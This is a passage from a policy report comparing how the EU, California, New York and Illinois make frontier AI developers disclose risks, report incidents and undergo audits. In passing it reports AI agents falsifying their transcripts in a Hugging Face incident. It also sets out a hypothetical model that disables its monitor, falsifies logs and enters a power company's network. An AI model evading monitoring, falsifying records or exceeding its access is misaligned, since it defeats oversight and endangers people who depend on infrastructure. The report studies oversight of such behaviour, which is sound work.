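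These measures address leaks by evaluators but don't determine what the public may read. In the Hugging Face report, for example, OpenAI redacted some of the context about how it had trained and used the main model involved. Readers therefore have less information for judging whether another model might behave the same way.

Inspections also require money and staff time. Besides the API credits, this one took the time of nine OpenAI researchers, who spoke to the investigators in some depth during a busy period, and of others who assembled the data. On August 3, METR proposed a broader set of records, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing ones because collecting the rest would take substantial extra time. Twelve days later, OpenAI supplied a set that METR considered nearly complete for the period under investigation. METR found the falsified transcripts in those records.

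## Laws and oversight regimes: who sees what

Labs can withdraw access they give evaluators voluntarily, so several governments have made some disclosure compulsory. How open an oversight regime is depends partly on what companies must reveal and whether it goes to the public, a government office or an auditor. It also depends on how much the government discloses about its own rules, findings and reasons, who helped write the rules, and whether outsiders can contest a decision. A regime can be open in some of these ways and closed in others. For example, a state could collect a detailed report of every accident and publish none of them, or consult the public for a year on a rule that makes companies reveal almost nothing.

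### The regimes side by side

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, set the American pattern. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template. They cover "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and reserve most duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. California added SB 813, on independent verifiers, in September 2026.

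The European Union's AI Act covers many more models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Meta declined to sign the code but still has to obey the Act.

| Regime | Published information | Confidential reports | Outside audit | Whistleblower protection | Open models | Public participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
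| EU AI Act and code | Summary of training data; some risk summaries under the code | Technical documents on request; serious incidents; full risk reports under the code | The code asks for external evaluators in most high-risk cases | EU whistleblower directive | Exempt from some documentation, unless they pose systemic risk | Consultation on drafts of the code |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Incidents within 15 days; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | None | Yes, for safety staff | Same rules as closed models | Anyone may report an incident |
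| California SB 813 | No new duty on developers | No new duty on developers | State designates verifiers; no duty to hire one | None | No separate rule | Working groups advise on standards |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Incidents within 72 hours; quarterly summaries | Every year from 2028 | Yes, for safety staff | Same rules as closed models | Anyone may report an incident |
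| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus a list of large developers | Incidents within 72 hours; quarterly summaries | None | None in the Act | Same rules as closed models; some academic research exempt | Anyone may report an incident |
| US voluntary measures, 2026 | No legal duty | Government reviews some models before release | The White House accord provides for an external auditor | No new protection | Reportedly outside the review | None required |

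The SB 813 row follows the legislature's digest of the bill. The voluntary measures are not based on a statute. A safety framework is a company's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The three state laws define these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

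### What is in force

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. The rewritten version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), but its framework and audit duties start a year later. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began.

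The voluntary measures depend on companies' cooperation. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that six companies had agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that ignored the accord would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

Most of the table therefore shows what the rules require or what companies have promised, not what anyone has enforced. Nobody can have broken Illinois's audit rule yet. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 "loss of control" incidents, but these are unproven. SB 53's reporting rule covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the alleged incidents do not amount to 80 breaches of that rule.

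Maximum fines also differ. California's is $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue. The EU's maximum, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $300 million. A small fine can still matter if customers and investors care about the violation, but a company that expects a report to cost it more than $1 million has a financial reason to stay silent.

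The state laws may also face federal opposition. Government Technology reported in December 2025 that states could lose broadband funding under an executive order if they did not comply with its limits on AI regulation. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. California and Illinois also let developers meet some or all of their state duties by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has designated. In Illinois, that rule must include independent audits.

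### Which incidents count

Companies have to report only "critical safety incidents", which the three states define narrowly. Three of the four categories require actual harm: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals model weights, death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

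It is doubtful that this definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. No deaths or injuries were reported. The fourth category might apply, because some agents had falsified their transcripts and their benchmark was designed to test hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. The same argument could apply to the intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal. One of the year's best-known AI incidents might therefore have required no report, even if all three laws had been in force.

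The narrow definition spares state offices from sorting through thousands of minor faults, but it leaves out accidents without victims, which are often the best warnings. A company that reports only harmful losses of control tells the state about the problem too late to prevent the harm.

The laws cover internal models better than published model cards, which tend to leave them out. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A state attorney general can sue over a false statement, while a disclosure index can only record that the company made it.

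### Illinois's annual audit

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that Illinois requires independent verification, while the other state laws rely on developers' own documents. SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.

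These terms address some of the concerns about voluntary inspections. A developer can't refuse an audit or withhold the necessary records. But it still chooses the auditor, who may want the contract again next year. The Act doesn't define the financial interests it bans, so the ban may not exclude a firm that does other business with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

The audit's scope is also limited. The auditor checks whether the company has published what it must and followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. The auditor is not explicitly told to check whether the company reported every incident, because the audit covers the Act's section on frameworks and transparency, and the duty to report incidents is in another section. But the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, which gives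 a determined auditor a reason to check.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security or public safety, but must normally describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. Under the Act, a private auditor may therefore routinely see more than the officials who enforce the law.

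In CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, a representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, objects instead that private firms would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The Act does require auditors to have demonstrated competence and access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, but it doesn't require an exam or licence.

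California's SB 813 requires a state agency to act by January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, according to the legislature's digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The digest mentions no duty on developers to hire these organizations. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits but has no system for approving auditors. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405, a companion measure on AI auditors, also became law, but the final digest contains no such condition.

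### One incident in two states

Suppose a large developer is using an unreleased model to write software in 2028. The model turns off the program that monitors it, falsifies the logs and enters a power company's control network. Staff stop it before anyone is hurt. On March 1, they find enough evidence to believe this happened, and on March 10 they confirm it. The company accepts that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so the incident counts under both California and Illinois law.

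| Who learns | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| State | A short report by March 25 | A short report by March 4 |
| Auditor | No auditor required | Unredacted records, if they are needed to check compliance |
| Public | Anonymised totals in the state's next annual report, around January 2029 | A redacted audit report, if the auditor covers the incident; anonymised totals by January 1, 2029 |

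The state deadlines fall three weeks apart because the reporting periods differ in length and start at different times. California allows 15 days from when the company discovers an incident, which this example takes to mean when it confirms one. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If the danger to life were imminent, both states would require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that danger.

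Neither report has to be detailed. Illinois asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The company may amend its report as it learns more but doesn't have to. The state would learn about the intrusion quickly, but might not learn how the model escaped its monitoring.

The auditor could learn much more, though possibly much later, because the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. If the auditor delivered its report on November 1, the company would have to publish a redacted version by December 1, nine months after finding the evidence. An auditor who finished in February would not learn of the incident until the following year.

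The power company might learn nothing from any of these documents. The reporting rules do not require the developer to warn the power company, although other laws or contracts may. An official who received the report could pass on a warning, but the power company's security would depend on somebody doing so promptly.

A developer that signed the EU's code would face shorter deadlines for some incidents than California sets. The code allows two days for an initial report of a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It also calls for updates and a final report. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, should therefore get a fuller account than Illinois's short statement provides. These reports are also confidential.

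### What confidentiality gains and costs

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The California Legislature justified its exemption by saying that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. In the example, a public report on March 4 might show other attackers how to enter the same control network before the power company had secured it. A company's lawyers would probably also let engineers write more frankly to an office that cannot publish the report.

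Confidential reporting can give the state information that companies would not publish voluntarily. For example, no company is likely to publish a quarterly account of how its unreleased models might escape control. The state can also compare reports from competing companies, which no single company can do, and may notice that two companies have had the same failure.

The public cannot tell whether officials understood a report or acted on it, and so has little more evidence for judging the regulator than for judging the company. The laws require the state offices to review developers' reports, but not to publish their conclusions about each one. Officials may, but need not, send the reports to legislators, who could check the office's work.

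Annual totals help only a little. Suppose five companies submit reports and the state announces two incidents. Readers would not know whether one company had both, whether either incident involved a product they use, or whether the other companies were careful or had failed to notice anything. Naming the companies would resolve some of these questions without revealing how an attack worked.

A better compromise would be for the state to keep a report confidential while the victim fixed the problem, then publish the company's name, the type of failure and the official response after, say, 90 days, unless the state publicly explained why it needed longer. New York's office could take steps toward this without a new statute, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets it consider requiring further publication, including of information after an incident.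 Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's rulemaking powers as broad.

Whistleblowers provide another check on what companies report. California and Illinois forbid retaliation against employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents if they report certain concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. Illinois also protects reports to its emergency management agency. In California, once an employee shows that protected activity contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

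Neither state's list includes outside evaluators, and Illinois's also omits the auditor that the same Act requires. These omissions matter in disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissed researchers and their contact with evaluators. Other employment laws might still protect such people, but an employee would need a lawyer to find out.

### Who wrote the rules, and who can object

The legislatures published their bills and votes, so these regimes are more open than the companies they regulate. But the public had little time to respond to some important changes. Illinois's SB 315 was introduced under the title "BUSINESS-TECH", and its first Senate floor amendment came more than a year later, on May 11, 2026, according to LegiScan. Three more followed, and the sponsor filed the last on May 21, the day the Senate passed the bill. The House approved it six days later, 110 to 0.

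The later amendments addressed concerns from several parties, including Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and a group called Secure AI, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The changes clarified who could be an auditor and how to protect companies' proprietary information. Consulting a company that will have to open its files is reasonable, since it knows where a badly worded rule could expose secrets. But that company also has an interest in how much can be redacted, and a member of the public who read the bill in early May would not have seen the final terms.

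In New York, Governor Hochul and legislative leaders settled much of the RAISE Act's text in negotiations. Hochul argued that the original bill's duties were broad and not specific enough. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she proposed California's 15-day deadline, and that legislators won back the 72-hour rule. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill required a third-party review of the safety plan and protection for employees who flag risks. The amended Act has neither. Readers can compare the versions to see what changed, but not what each side gave up in exchange.

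SB 813 changed even more. An early version would have let private bodies certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have been presumed in lawsuits to have taken reasonable care. The final digest contains no such legal advantage, but it requires the agency to set up stakeholder working groups and report their findings to the legislature. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records amendments as late as August 26, four days before both houses approved the bill.

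The EU consulted more widely on its code. Independent experts led the drafting. Hundreds of companies, academics and civil-society groups commented, and the public could read successive drafts. Companies can also challenge the Commission's fines in court.

Outsiders have fewer ways to challenge a regulator that does nothing. Members of the public can report incidents in all three American states, but officials are required to review only the reports from developers. Only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out any new right for private citizens to sue under their Acts. This protects developers from many weak lawsuits, but it makes the attorney general's decision not to act very hard to contest.

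Both New York and Illinois will publish the names of large developers that have filed disclosure statements. New York's published list will omit only contact details (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, 2026). This disclosure is modest, but it lets journalists and researchers notice when a company they expect to see is missing.

### Three ways to treat open models

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of some open-source models from preparing technical documents for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a free and open licence. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

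The argument for the exemption is that outsiders can examine a published model themselves, so extra paperwork adds less than it would for a closed one. The exemption also spares university groups and small companies paperwork that might stop them publishing. But the exempted documents would cover some information that the weights do not reveal, such as the developer's test results. The exemption also encourages open-washing, so regulators have to enforce a definition of "open source". The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict use, so Meta's Muse Spark Open probably does not qualify because of its revenue limit.

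The three American states make no such distinction. Their definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, which covers publishing the weights. Their rules apply based on the computing power used to train the model and the developer's revenue. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train by the usual approximation (assuming it uses all its parameters for every token). The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, while the three states would not count it as a frontier model.

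Applying the same rules to open and closed models makes sense if the danger comes from what a model can do. It also stops a company from escaping oversight by publishing its weights. But some duties work poorly for open models. A developer can describe its safeguards in a framework, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove those safeguards. The states also let a developer publish its risk summary with the weights, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to object before a release that nobody can reverse.

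The laws partly adopt the idea of marginal risk by excluding from "catastrophic risk" any danger from information that is already publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook, but not to a rival's model, to show that its own model adds nothing. This prevents each new release from looking harmless compared with the one before.

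The federal review announced in August reportedly takes a third approach and covers only the most powerful closed models for now. Excluding open models is hard to defend on safety grounds alone, given the hacking ability that testers found in GLM-5.3. Critics can object that review before release matters most when the release is permanent. The exclusion may still make sense as industrial policy. Supporters could argue that a review might delay American open models while Chinese ones, whose developers have no duty to take part, remain available. Cyber defenders would then have to choose between older American models and foreign ones.

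A government has much weaker options for restricting an open model after its release. It can order websites to remove the files, forbid cloud companies to host the model, or stop public bodies from using it. Such orders would affect businesses with a known address much more than criminals. If 10,000 people had downloaded the weights and 99% deleted them on request, any of the remaining 100 could upload them again.

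Restrictions on hosting could help limit misuse of the largest models, which many people can run only on rented computers. The restrictions become less effective as chips improve and developers produce smaller models with the same abilities. They would also affect researchers and small companies that rent computers for legitimate work. A well-funded attacker could use a provider in another country.
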